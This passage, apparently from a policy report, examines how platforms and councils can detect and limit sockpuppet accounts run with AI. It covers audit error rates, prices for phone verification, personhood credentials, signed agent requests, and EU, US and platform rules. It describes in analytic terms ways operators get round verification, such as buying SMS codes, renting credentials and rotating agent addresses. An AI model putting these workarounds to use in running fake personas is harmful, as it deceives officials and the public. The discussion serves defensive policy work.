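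Published appeal figures are easy to misread. Suppose the forum removes 700 accounts, 300 of which belong to innocent people. Sixty of the innocent people appeal and win, while 40 guilty operators appeal and lose. The forum could truthfully report that it reversed 60% of the decisions people appealed, or fewer than 9% of its removals. Neither figure shows the true error rate of 43%, because most of the innocent people never appealed.

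To find the real rate, the forum has to draw its own random sample of decisions and investigate them with evidence the detector didn't use. If the detector compared text, the auditors might look at login records or contact the account holders. Auditors who also compare text will tend to be misled by the same resemblance. They should sample some unflagged accounts as well, because that is the only way to find out what the detector missed.

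Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend auditing errors separately for each community, and caution against using any of the detectors they tested without human review. Separate audits need much larger samples than an overall one. If a detector wrongly flagged 30% of a community's innocent accounts, a sample of eight such accounts would contain no false flags about one time in 17. The lack of false flags among the eight Israeli channels is therefore weak evidence that the detector rarely flags such channels wrongly. A platform would need to check a few hundred innocent accounts from each community before it could rule out a false-positive rate of 1% or more.

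## Tying accounts to people and operators

A forum that asks flagged accounts to prove they belong to separate people needs a proof that operators can't easily buy. The usual test, a code sent by text message, is weak because operators can buy codes for a few cents each. Most of their accounts would pass, and many of the accounts that failed might belong to honest people who share a phone or don't own one.

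A better check would either make each extra account more expensive or let the site count how many accounts one person has. It doesn't have to be perfect. Schroeder and colleagues argue that technical defences can't stop every attempt, so they should aim to make an operation more expensive and easier to discover.

### What the common checks prove and cost

| Check | What passing it proves | How an operator pays for more accounts | Whom it shuts out |
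|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Somebody paid | The fee, or a stolen card | People with little money |
| Phone number | Somebody received a code | About $0.08 to $4.93 each | People without their own phone |
| Identity document | Somebody has a document or a convincing picture of one | Forgeries, or accounts that have already passed | People without papers |
| Biometric scan | This body is new to the system | Paying people to be scanned | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
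| Vouching | Existing members accept the newcomer | Winning over some members | People who know no members |
| Personhood credential | An issuer accepted this person once | Renting or stealing other people's credentials | Anyone no accepted issuer will enrol |

The best price data are for phone numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the businesses that sell text-message verifications for fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying the shopkeeper's forty accounts would have cost him about $4 with British numbers and nearly $200 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

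When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference arose because many platforms block virtual numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

High prices in one country also give little protection if an operator can register accounts in another. On Telegram and WhatsApp, other users can see a phone number's country, so an operator who wants to pass as local needs local numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

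One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms. If a card costs $5 and a supplier uses it on 200 sites, each verification costs 2.5 cents. A platform that looks only at the retail price of a SIM card will therefore greatly overestimate its protection. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies the general problem of how much an additional identity costs when a system admits people based on some resource.

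Fees are simpler, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that they fall hardest on people with low incomes.

Identity documents are scarcer than phone numbers, but a website often receives only a picture of the document. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fabricate a selfie of someone holding a matching driving licence, and that criminals can buy real photographs of people holding their passports. A passport's chip is much harder to fake because the government cryptographically signs the data on it. Even then, an operator can buy an account that somebody else has verified. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that had supposedly passed China's real-name check. Document checks also require honest users to give the site their names and dates of birth, when it only needs to know that they are separate people.

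A biometric check compares a measurement, such as an iris scan, with those of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone has an iris, so more people can use this check than one that requires a passport, though its accuracy may differ between demographic groups and everyone has to trust the scanner. The check limits how many accounts an operator can open with their own irises, but they can pay other people to get scanned and hand over the accounts.

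Vouching relies on the pattern of links between members. Methods such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest members are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones, so trust that spreads outwards from known honest members rarely reaches the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews the weaknesses of this approach, including attacks at the edge of a network that can defeat some of these methods. Cheng and Friedman also proved that a reputation system can't resist fake accounts if it scores everyone purely by the pattern of links. An operator could copy the whole network using fake accounts, and the copy of the most trusted member would score as well as the original. To prevent this, the system has to start from particular members chosen as trusted.

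Duniter, software for currencies that pay their members a basic income, uses vouching. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), its members certify each other under rules about the network's shape and timing. AI swarms could weaken such schemes, because a persona that chats with members for months might persuade them to vouch for it.

All these checks leave a community suspicious of newcomers, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick showed that this suspicion is a drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to replace, and proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. Personhood credentials are a modern version of that idea.

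### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it on different sites without anyone being able to identify them or connect their visits. One way to build such a system is as follows:

1. A resident visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
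2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid credentials and never sees the secret.
3. When she joins a website, her phone proves that it holds the secret for one of the keys on the list, without showing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.
4. Her phone also calculates a tag from her secret and the site's name, and proves that it did so correctly.
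5. The site stores the tag and refuses a second account with the same one.

The tag is f(secret, site name), where f is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and site name always produce the same tag, but changing the site name produces a tag that looks unrelated. Cryptographers call such a tag a nullifier.

Suppose that the council's planning page and a support forum for abuse survivors both require a credential. The shopkeeper and the woman hiding from her former partner each join both sites. With made-up tags, the sites would store this:

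| | Planning page | Support forum |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 20bd | 88a4 |
| Woman in hiding | 7f3a | c91e |

When the shopkeeper tries to register his second objector, his phone produces the same tag, 20bd, and the council rejects the registration. The woman can use a different invented name on each site. If the two sites compare their lists, they find no tag in common, and the issuer can't help them because it doesn't know her secret. The sites might still connect her accounts by her network address or because she mentions the same dog on both.

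A site can also allow more than one account per person. If each tag depends on the site's name and a number from one to three, each person can open up to three accounts that the site can't link to each other. This would suit someone who needs two pseudonyms on one forum, and it would limit the shopkeeper to three objectors.

The limit is higher if the site accepts several issuers. With three issuers and one account per credential, the shopkeeper could register three times by himself. To reach forty accounts, he would need the credentials of at least 13 other people, even if each had enrolled with all three issuers.

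Lost credentials create another gap. If the issuer replaces a lost secret with a new one, the holder's tags change and every site treats them as a new person. Someone who "loses" a credential every month could collect twelve accounts on a site in a year. The site can prevent this by regularly requiring a new proof for each account and suspending accounts without one, but then people who really lose their credentials need a way to recover their accounts.

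### Credentials in use by late 2026

The largest private scheme is World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led its early development. *Personhood credentials* had some authors who worked at OpenAI, including Adler and Hitzig, but the paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

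World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites World's more recent count of about 18 million verified people, roughly one in 450 worldwide. A site that accepted only World ID would therefore exclude nearly everyone. In October 2026, World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

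Dina (2026) reported in July, in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, that the money from the sale would help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. X takes the cheaper approach of requiring a unique phone number from each contributor to Community Notes, its system for letting users add context to posts. Verifying a fake X account costs about $0.10 on average, according to the Cambridge index.

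The European Union may soon have a much broader base for credentials. Every member state has to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds identification data that the state issues once per person. Porcelli proposes using it to give people anonymous tokens, which work like this:

- The wallet shows its identification data to a single issuer, without revealing attributes such as a name.
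- The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later.
- The person's browser spends one token each time it starts a session on a participating site.

The current wallet design can't enforce the limit per person. The issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, but users can delete a pseudonym and get another. If the issuer allowed ten tokens a month, the shopkeeper could use four pseudonyms to appear as forty visitors. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) suggests limiting the number of pseudonyms to stop a small group of people from running many accounts. The wallet's technical framework requires such a limit, but Porcelli found that the current design doesn't support it.

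Browser developers are working on a third approach, called PACT, which uses things people already have, such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. It needs no new enrolment, but an operator can get these things as cheaply as anyone else. Porcelli also notes that the current draft calculates its tag from the credential and the time period but not the site. The tag would then either identify a person across sites or restrict them to one site per period, a problem that site-specific tags avoid.

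### Counting the agents behind one person

A personhood credential can show that a human vouches for an account, but not that the human writes its posts. In Porcelli's design, people may let a program spend their tokens, and the site can't detect whether the person or the program spent them. That is reasonable for someone whose assistant reads the news for them. It would be a problem if a site accepted any number of agents as long as each had a human behind it, because one verified person could then send forty agents.

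Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World's new tools for banks also include agent verification. For the planning page, such a check would have to show whether each agent answers to a person and whether two agents answer to the same person.

Agents can't easily have personhood credentials of their own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that these credentials rely on each person having one body or one place in a social network, but anyone can copy an agent for almost nothing. It concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct, and suggests a future one might rely on statements from operators or on deposits.

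Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system should have an agent identifier, linked to information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. If the shopkeeper ran forty instances, the council would see forty identifiers. It could tell that one person ran them all only if the identifiers also reliably identified the operator.

**Signed requests.** Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is writing a standard that lets agents identify themselves to websites. Under the September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then limit or block requests signed under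 that identity, much as it can with IP addresses today. Another agent can't claim the same identity without the secret key.

A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a standard file in which an agent's provider can state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. This would help a website recognise an unusually busy crawler, but a dishonest provider could enter false information.

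Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless. An agent can switch from one address to another, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this because it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. If the shopkeeper set up forty addresses, his agents would look unrelated.

Conversely, the council could treat a company's address as a single operator when forty residents use that company's assistant. The draft also advises against keys that identify individual humans, since websites could use them for tracking. A signature is therefore a poor basis for counting people, though it works well for holding a company responsible for how fast its agents make requests.

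**Delegation.** To count agents by the person behind them, a site needs a link from each agent to that person. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could provide this link without revealing the person's name. In a combined system, the shopkeeper's phone would first give the council his usual tag, 20bd. It would then sign a permission that identifies an agent's key, lists what the agent may do and expires after a week. The agent would attach the permission to its signed requests, and the council would count everything the agent did against 20bd.

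This would let the council set a quota for each operator. If each person could make 100 requests a day, the forty agents would have to share them, averaging 2.5 each. If each person could submit one objection, only one of the forty agents could submit one. The council would also know that the agents answered to the same person, which might matter if they were bidding against each other or recommending the same builder.

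Parts of this system exist. Porcelli describes work that extends common login standards so that people can delegate tasks to an agent and restrict what it does. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, but Meunier and Major say an extra signature doesn't by itself mean anybody authorised the agent. Their draft doesn't cover delegation or the authentication of human users.

The council would have to require the permission from every agent, because an operator who wanted to look like forty people would leave it out. It would also need a rule for companies, which aren't people but may have good reasons to run many agents. The EU wallet regulations include identification data for organisations, which could support a quota per company. An operator could still get around the quota by setting up more companies, so its effectiveness would depend on how well company registrations are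 checked.

### Which objections hold

**Renting and theft.** The most serious practical problem is that people can sell the use of a credential. Idena, a scheme that verified people through tests they all took at the same time, had only several thousand members in 2022. Porcelli cites a study that found 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts by May of that year. The people who ran most of the account pools, at best, paid participants for access to their keys.

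AI agents can also look for sellers themselves. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where agents offer human workers money for tasks that include credential fraud, with a median payment of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, the shopkeeper would pay $1,000 for forty accounts, compared with $4 for British phone verifications. The higher price might still be worthwhile if the flats threatened his business.

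Porcelli replies that people who rent out their only identity on a site can't use it themselves. This is a good deterrent on a site they care about, but someone in another town loses nothing by selling access to the council's planning page. The site can also block a rented tag after misconduct, so the operator has to find another person instead of buying another phone number. The defence raises the price of extra accounts but doesn't make the limit absolute. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such schemes work only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

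Stolen credentials are somewhat easier to deal with because the victim wants them back. An issuer can cancel them or make them expire quickly, though quick expiry means everyone has to renew more often.

**The issuer's power.** A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and every site that trusted it would accept them. It could also refuse to enrol people it disliked. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that nobody depends on just one. This protects users from unfair refusal but leaves sites exposed to fake credentials. If a council accepts five issuers and one of them sells credentials, the shopkeeper can buy them there. Having several issuers works well only if someone audits them and sites can quickly stop accepting a bad one.

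An early design for the EU digital identity wallet raised surveillance concerns because it included a "Pseudonym Provider" that could connect pseudonyms to real identities. The campaign group epicenter.works called the provider unnecessary and dangerous. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also worried about such links and wanted pseudonyms to be the default for transactions.

Site-specific tags are a strong reply because no company or government has a list that connects them. But this reply applies only to the full design, which current wallets don't yet support. In Porcelli's version for today's wallets, a state that ran the issuer or obtained its records could see who had collected tokens and how often, though not where they used them. The timing would also make it easier to identify someone who collected a token just before visiting a site.

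Adler and colleagues also argue that without personhood credentials, sites may demand full identity documents instead. Age checks in some US states offer some support for this. Porcelli cites a study finding that one provider served over 60% of the sites that verify ages, and often required face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person was visiting. A personhood credential would be an improvement on those checks, but it would add a requirement on forums that currently have none.

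**People without documents.** About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. The EU wallet would also exclude residents of other countries and people without a suitable device. Biometrics or vouching could reach some of these people. A site could also make credentials optional, but if it labels users without them as unverified, readers may ignore those users, which can make credentials a requirement in practice. The council could let residents without a credential comment in person at the town hall, where staff can see that they are separate people. A global forum can't do this, so the problem of exclusion largely remains there.

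**Dissidents.** A government that controls credentials can refuse them to its critics or cancel them later. In Porcelli's design, cancelling a person's identification data stops them from getting new tokens, but their existing tokens work until the end of the period. Tags prevent the government from learning what a dissident posts, but they don't help someone who never receives a credential. Foreign or private issuers could provide one, unless the government blocks them too. A platform with users in such countries therefore shouldn't make a state credential the only way to post.

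### Limits on numbers and evidence of common control

| Scheme | Does it limit one operator's accounts? | Does it reveal common control to the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, phone numbers, pictures of documents | No, it only raises the cost | Only if the operator reuses a card, number or document |
| Vouching | Loosely | No |
| Credential with one account per person | Yes, to the credentials the operator can get | Yes, when the same holder tries to register again |
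| Credential with several unlinked accounts per person | Yes, at a higher number | No |
| Signed agent requests | No | Only if the operator keeps using one address that nobody else shares |
| Delegation tied to a personhood tag | Yes, including agents | Yes, without a name |

The council could use the one-account credential for planning objections, where it matters that each person is counted only once. A discussion forum might do better with several unlinked accounts per person. Signed requests would work for managing traffic on both.

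Every "yes" in the table depends on the operator using only his own credentials. If the shopkeeper rents credentials from forty people, the council will see forty valid tags, each belonging to a different real person. Its credential records won't show that one person controls the accounts, so it will need other evidence, such as all forty accounts logging in from one laptop or repeating the same mistake about the building's height.

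## What laws, platforms and AI providers require

Even if the council proves that one shopkeeper wrote all forty objections, it may struggle to find a law he has broken. Rules against online deception can require people to disclose four things: that software runs an account, that AI made a text or picture, who paid for a message, and that several accounts share an operator. Only the last would show a councillor that the forty objections should count as one. Legislators have mostly addressed the first three, and the fourth appears mainly in consumer law and in websites' own rules.

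### Disclosing that an account is automated

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this duty in place. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they offer the system there.

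The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. People must be told no later than their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, such as an undercover police agent, or to interactions that are obviously artificial, which the Commission limits to cases where there is almost no doubt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the duty, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

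The guidelines go further for agents: an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the shopkeeper's forty agents all did this, every objection would carry his name and the councillor would know to count them as one opinion. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, pointed out that the Act never uses the word "agent". A court might well decide that the extra disclosure is good practice and not a legal duty.

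The duty also covers only direct interaction. If the shopkeeper's agents post objections and answer replies, their provider has to make them disclose that they are AI. If he copies the same text from a chatbot and pastes it into the page himself, Article 50(1) does not apply, although the councillor reads the same objections. He could also write his own program around a freely downloadable model. The model's developer would probably have no duty under the article, because it covers complete AI systems and not their components. The shopkeeper would arguably become the provider, so disclosure would depend on the person running the fake personas.

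California's law is older and much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, produced without a person. Using one is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and the law places no duties on platforms. A planning consultation is neither a sale nor an election, so the shopkeeper's agents could pose as residents without breaking this law.

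California's bot law sets no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the statute gives private individuals no right to sue, though regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed some of these gaps. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose, to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. Each violation would have carried a civil penalty of $1,000. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it had gone no further by July 2026. Maine passed a law in 2025 that bars chatbots from misleading consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human, but it applies only to trade.

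Apart from the Commission's extra line about agents, none of these duties would reveal common control. If forty bots were all honestly labelled, a reader still couldn't tell whether they were under common control or belonged to forty different residents.

### Disclosing that AI made the content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The July amendment gives systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers can't see the marks, and the Act does not require a website that only hosts the content to keep or look for them.

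Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who decide how to use an AI system, to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The shopkeeper's objections probably qualify, because the Commission counts opinions as information and includes local matters among those of public interest. One of its examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

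Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. The shopkeeper is protecting his business, so he would probably have to label his objections. A neighbour who ran forty accounts to save the view from her window probably would not have to, though she would mislead the council just as badly. If the shop has a turnover of €400,000, the shopkeeper could be fined at most 3% of that, or €12,000.

Deployers can also leave out the label if a human has properly reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects a real check of the facts, and it expects the responsible person's identity and contact details to be easy to find. This exception would not help the shopkeeper much, because he would have to identify himself as the person responsible for publishing the objections.

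But if he only adds the labels, the page shows forty objections marked as AI-generated, and the councillor may conclude that forty residents used chatbots. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, have the same limitation.

The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to society, and Article 35(1)(k) suggests marking realistic but false images, audio and video as one way to reduce them. The suggestion covers fakes made with any tool, but not text.

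### Disclosing who paid

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to show on whose behalf an advertisement appears and who paid for it. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels naming their sponsor. These rules would reveal the sponsor of a paid campaign against the flats, but the shopkeeper bought no advertisements and paid no spokespeople.

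The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) requires some company insiders to disclose their connection when they review the company's products. The disclosure must be unavoidable, so putting it behind a link is not enough. FTC staff add that even properly disclosed insider reviews may break the law if they noticeably raise a product's average rating, because shoppers may look only at the stars. Disclosure has the same limitation in any consultation where officials read only the total, because labeling each comment does not correct the count.

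### Disclosing that accounts share an operator

The same FTC rule comes closest to banning sockpuppets outright. Since October 2024, it has prohibited businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist. Advertising agencies and brokers can be liable too, but ordinary consumers can't. Websites that only host reviews are exempt and don't have to investigate them. The rule also prohibits a company from presenting a review site as independent when the company controls it. That provision directly targets hidden control, but it covers organisations and not personas.

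The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) bans buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signals for a commercial purpose if the person knew or should have known they were fake. According to FTC staff, fake signals include those from bots and from accounts that don't belong to a real individual.

Private individuals cannot sue under the rule, but the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). If the shopkeeper had used his forty accounts to review his own shop, and each review counted as one violation, he could face penalties of more than $2.1 million. The rule does not cover his use of the accounts to try to stop the flats next door, because an objection to a building plan is not a review.

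DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) describes ten warning letters the FTC sent in December 2025. In spring 2026, the FTC alleged that TruHeight, which sold supplements supposed to make children taller, had used automated profiles posing as real people to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. It also alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews. TruHeight settled, and the FTC imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company couldn't pay. TruHeight and its two principals paid $750,000 to settle all the allegations, including those about health claims. That is at most a few hundred dollars per fake review.

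In May 2026 the US government also sued a home repair business. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the business allegedly invented local firms, reviewed them itself and bought more reviews from others. The alleged deception depended on one business being behind all these firms, since customers thought they were choosing between separate local businesses.

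The FTC has been less willing to pursue the companies that supply the AI. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews. LexBlog reports that the agency later set the order aside because the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and the order burdened AI innovation.

European consumer law also bans fake reviews and prohibits traders from posing as consumers, and Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025. Like the American rule, these laws protect shoppers. The nearest duty outside commerce is in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services adds to risks such as harm to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The duty applies to the platform, so it does not make sockpuppetry unlawful for the operator, and the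 council's own website is far too small to be covered.

### What fraud law reached in the net neutrality case

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that New York's investigators found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

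Fake comments came in on both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. It hired marketing companies to recruit supporters, but they instead copied names and addresses they already had, and one used stolen data that had been posted online. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments by himself, using software and invented names.

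Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three more later agreed to pay $615,000. The combined total is slightly more than the industry group had spent on the campaign. These companies had used real people's identities without consent, so the state had identifiable victims and a clear falsehood to punish.

Investigators found that the industry group had hidden its involvement and ignored warning signs, but had not broken New York law because it had no "direct knowledge of fraud". The FTC's review rule is stricter, since a business that buys reviews can be liable if it should have known they were fake. If the group had been buying product reviews, the same warning signs might have been enough to make it liable.

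The shopkeeper's case is closer to the student's, because the retired nurse and the father don't exist, so nobody can complain that he stole their name. Impersonation law would apply to him if he had signed an objection with a real neighbour's name. Otherwise a prosecutor would need to show another kind of fraud, such as a false statement that a planning law specifically prohibits.

In *AIs and Fake Comments*, Schneier argues that investigators caught the 2017 scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can produce genuine-seeming comments at the same scale. An operator who can use AI to invent convincing people also has less need to steal real people's identities, and stealing identities was the part of the 2017 scheme that the law punished.

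### Facebook, X and Reddit

Platforms can ban behaviour that is legal. Facebook, Reddit and X all allow one person to have more than one identity in some form, but they restrict how people use them. Facebook offers extra profiles for different audiences, but Meta bans networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is behind them. Reddit lets people open alternative accounts but forbids using them to vote repeatedly or to get round a ban. X prohibits running accounts with overlapping purposes, such as similar personas with similar posts, or accounts that promote each other.

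If the planning debate took place on these sites, the shopkeeper would clearly break Meta's rule. On X, his accounts might not count as similar because their characters and opinions differ, but they also answer each other, which makes them easier to catch. On Reddit, his clearest breach would be using the accounts to upvote one another.

X's developer policy is also one of the few rules that require operators to identify themselves. Anyone who runs a bot through X's programming interface must state what the account is and who is responsible for it. If forty bots named the same person, it would be obvious that the same person controlled them. Like the EU's guidelines on agents, the policy depends on operators being willing to comply.

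The usual penalty is losing the accounts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they suspended or removed an account, so a wrongly suspended user can dispute the stated reasons.

### Wikipedia's system

Wikipedia has the most developed rules on shared control, because its editors settle disputes by discussion and need to know how many people are taking part. It allows alternative accounts for stated purposes. An editor might use one on public computers to protect a main account with special powers, or register a name similar to their own to prevent impersonation. Editors normally declare such accounts by linking the user pages to each other, but someone who needs privacy can tell the site's arbitration committee in confidence.

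People with a troubled history on Wikipedia may also abandon an account and start a new one without announcing it, as long as they are not escaping a ban and don't return to the old disputes. Wikipedia accepts this hidden common control because only one of the accounts is active.

Wikipedia requires bots to be approved before they start. The operator describes the task and how often the bot will edit, and a group of experienced editors discusses the request and usually orders a trial. An approved bot runs under its own labelled account, and its operator is responsible for what it does. Forty bots would therefore need forty labelled accounts, each with a named operator, and none could pose as a separate participant in a discussion. The site's terms of use also require paid editors to name their employer and client.

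When editors suspect a hidden link, they open a sockpuppet investigation:

1. The person who files it names the accounts and cites specific edits that suggest one operator.
2. If the evidence justifies it, one of a small number of trusted users compares the accounts' internet addresses and browser details. The site keeps these records for only about three months, and the rules forbid speculative searches.
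3. The checker reports a graded finding, from "confirmed" through "likely" and "possible" to "unrelated", usually without publishing the addresses.
4. An administrator decides whether to block the accounts, and other editors can strike their comments from the discussion.

Administrators can block accounts without technical records if the accounts behave similarly enough. In disputes, they may also treat several accounts with the same habits as one person when they can't tell them apart. This is practical for a website, where a mistake usually means that someone loses an account. In a planning consultation, the same rule could silence the forty residents who used the same chatbot, and they have more at stake than the right to edit an encyclopedia.

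### AI providers' usage policies

The company whose chatbot wrote the forty objections can act even if no law applies. The major providers prohibit this sort of deception, but they define it differently.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans inauthentic political campaigns. It also bars customers from coordinating malicious activity across several Claude accounts, so it covers an operator who controls many personas as well as one who controls many of the accounts that create them. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation. They also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, which could apply to a campaigner who uses ChatGPT openly under their own name. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits impersonating people, or passing off generated text as purely human work, in order to deceive, so a single fake resident would violate it.

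The shopkeeper seems to breach all three providers' rules. The resident who gets help with one sincere letter should be safe under Anthropic's and Google's rules, though OpenAI's ban on lobbying might cover her if the company read it broadly. In practice, she is unlikely to attract attention.

These policies bind only the provider's customers, and the main penalty is losing access. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups that used downloadable models had no account that a provider could close. A provider that bans the shopkeeper also has no general duty to tell the council, so the council may never learn why the objections stopped.

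### The forty objections under each rule

The table assumes that the debate is on the council's own website and that each law applies where the council is.

| Rule | Does it reach the shopkeeper's objections? | What the councillor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, interactive systems | Only if software posts and replies by itself | That each account is an AI, and perhaps for whom it acts |
| AI Act, public-interest text | Probably, because he is protecting his business | That AI wrote each objection |
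| Digital Services Act, risk duties | No, the website is too small | Nothing |
| California's bot law | No, there is no sale or election | Nothing |
| FTC review rule | No, objections aren't reviews | Nothing |
| Impersonation law | Only if he used real people's identities | That those people were not the authors |
| AI provider's usage policy | Yes, if the provider notices | Nothing, unless the provider tells the council |
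| Wikipedia's rules, if the council adopted them | Yes | That one person wrote all forty |

A law that made him label the accounts would still have some value, because the councillor might become suspicious of forty objections labelled as AI-written and ask for more evidence.

### Free speech and anonymity

Some of these gaps are deliberate. *AB 410* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) says that the committee raised serious free-speech concerns about the bot law in 2018, and the version that passed requires an intent to deceive. When the 2025 bill proposed dropping that condition, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a duty on all bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. It argued that people write chatbots and that some chatbots only deliver messages people wrote in advance.

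The committee replied that an AI has no free-speech rights of its own. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's decisions move further from any human choice. This argument might apply to an agent that was left unsupervised to gather support and opened accounts on its own initiative. It applies much less to the shopkeeper, who decided what to say and whom to say it to. The committee accepted that a person's free-speech rights may cover a bot closely tuned to that person's message.

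The committee's second reply was that disclosure rules restrict speech less than bans do, and that courts routinely uphold them. It cited *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), in which an appeals court let New York collect the names of charities' donors. That case is weak support because the Supreme Court later struck down a very similar Californian requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The committee also cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which another appeals court repeated that forcing people to speak raises the same constitutional problem as silencing them. A state that wants a disclosure rule must therefore show that the rule is needed and is no broader than necessary.

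Protection for anonymous speech is a separate objection to such rules. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. It held that anonymous political writing has an honourable history and that a state can't ban all of it to prevent some fraud. Some of her leaflets were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", so the protected speech included one woman writing as though she were a group.

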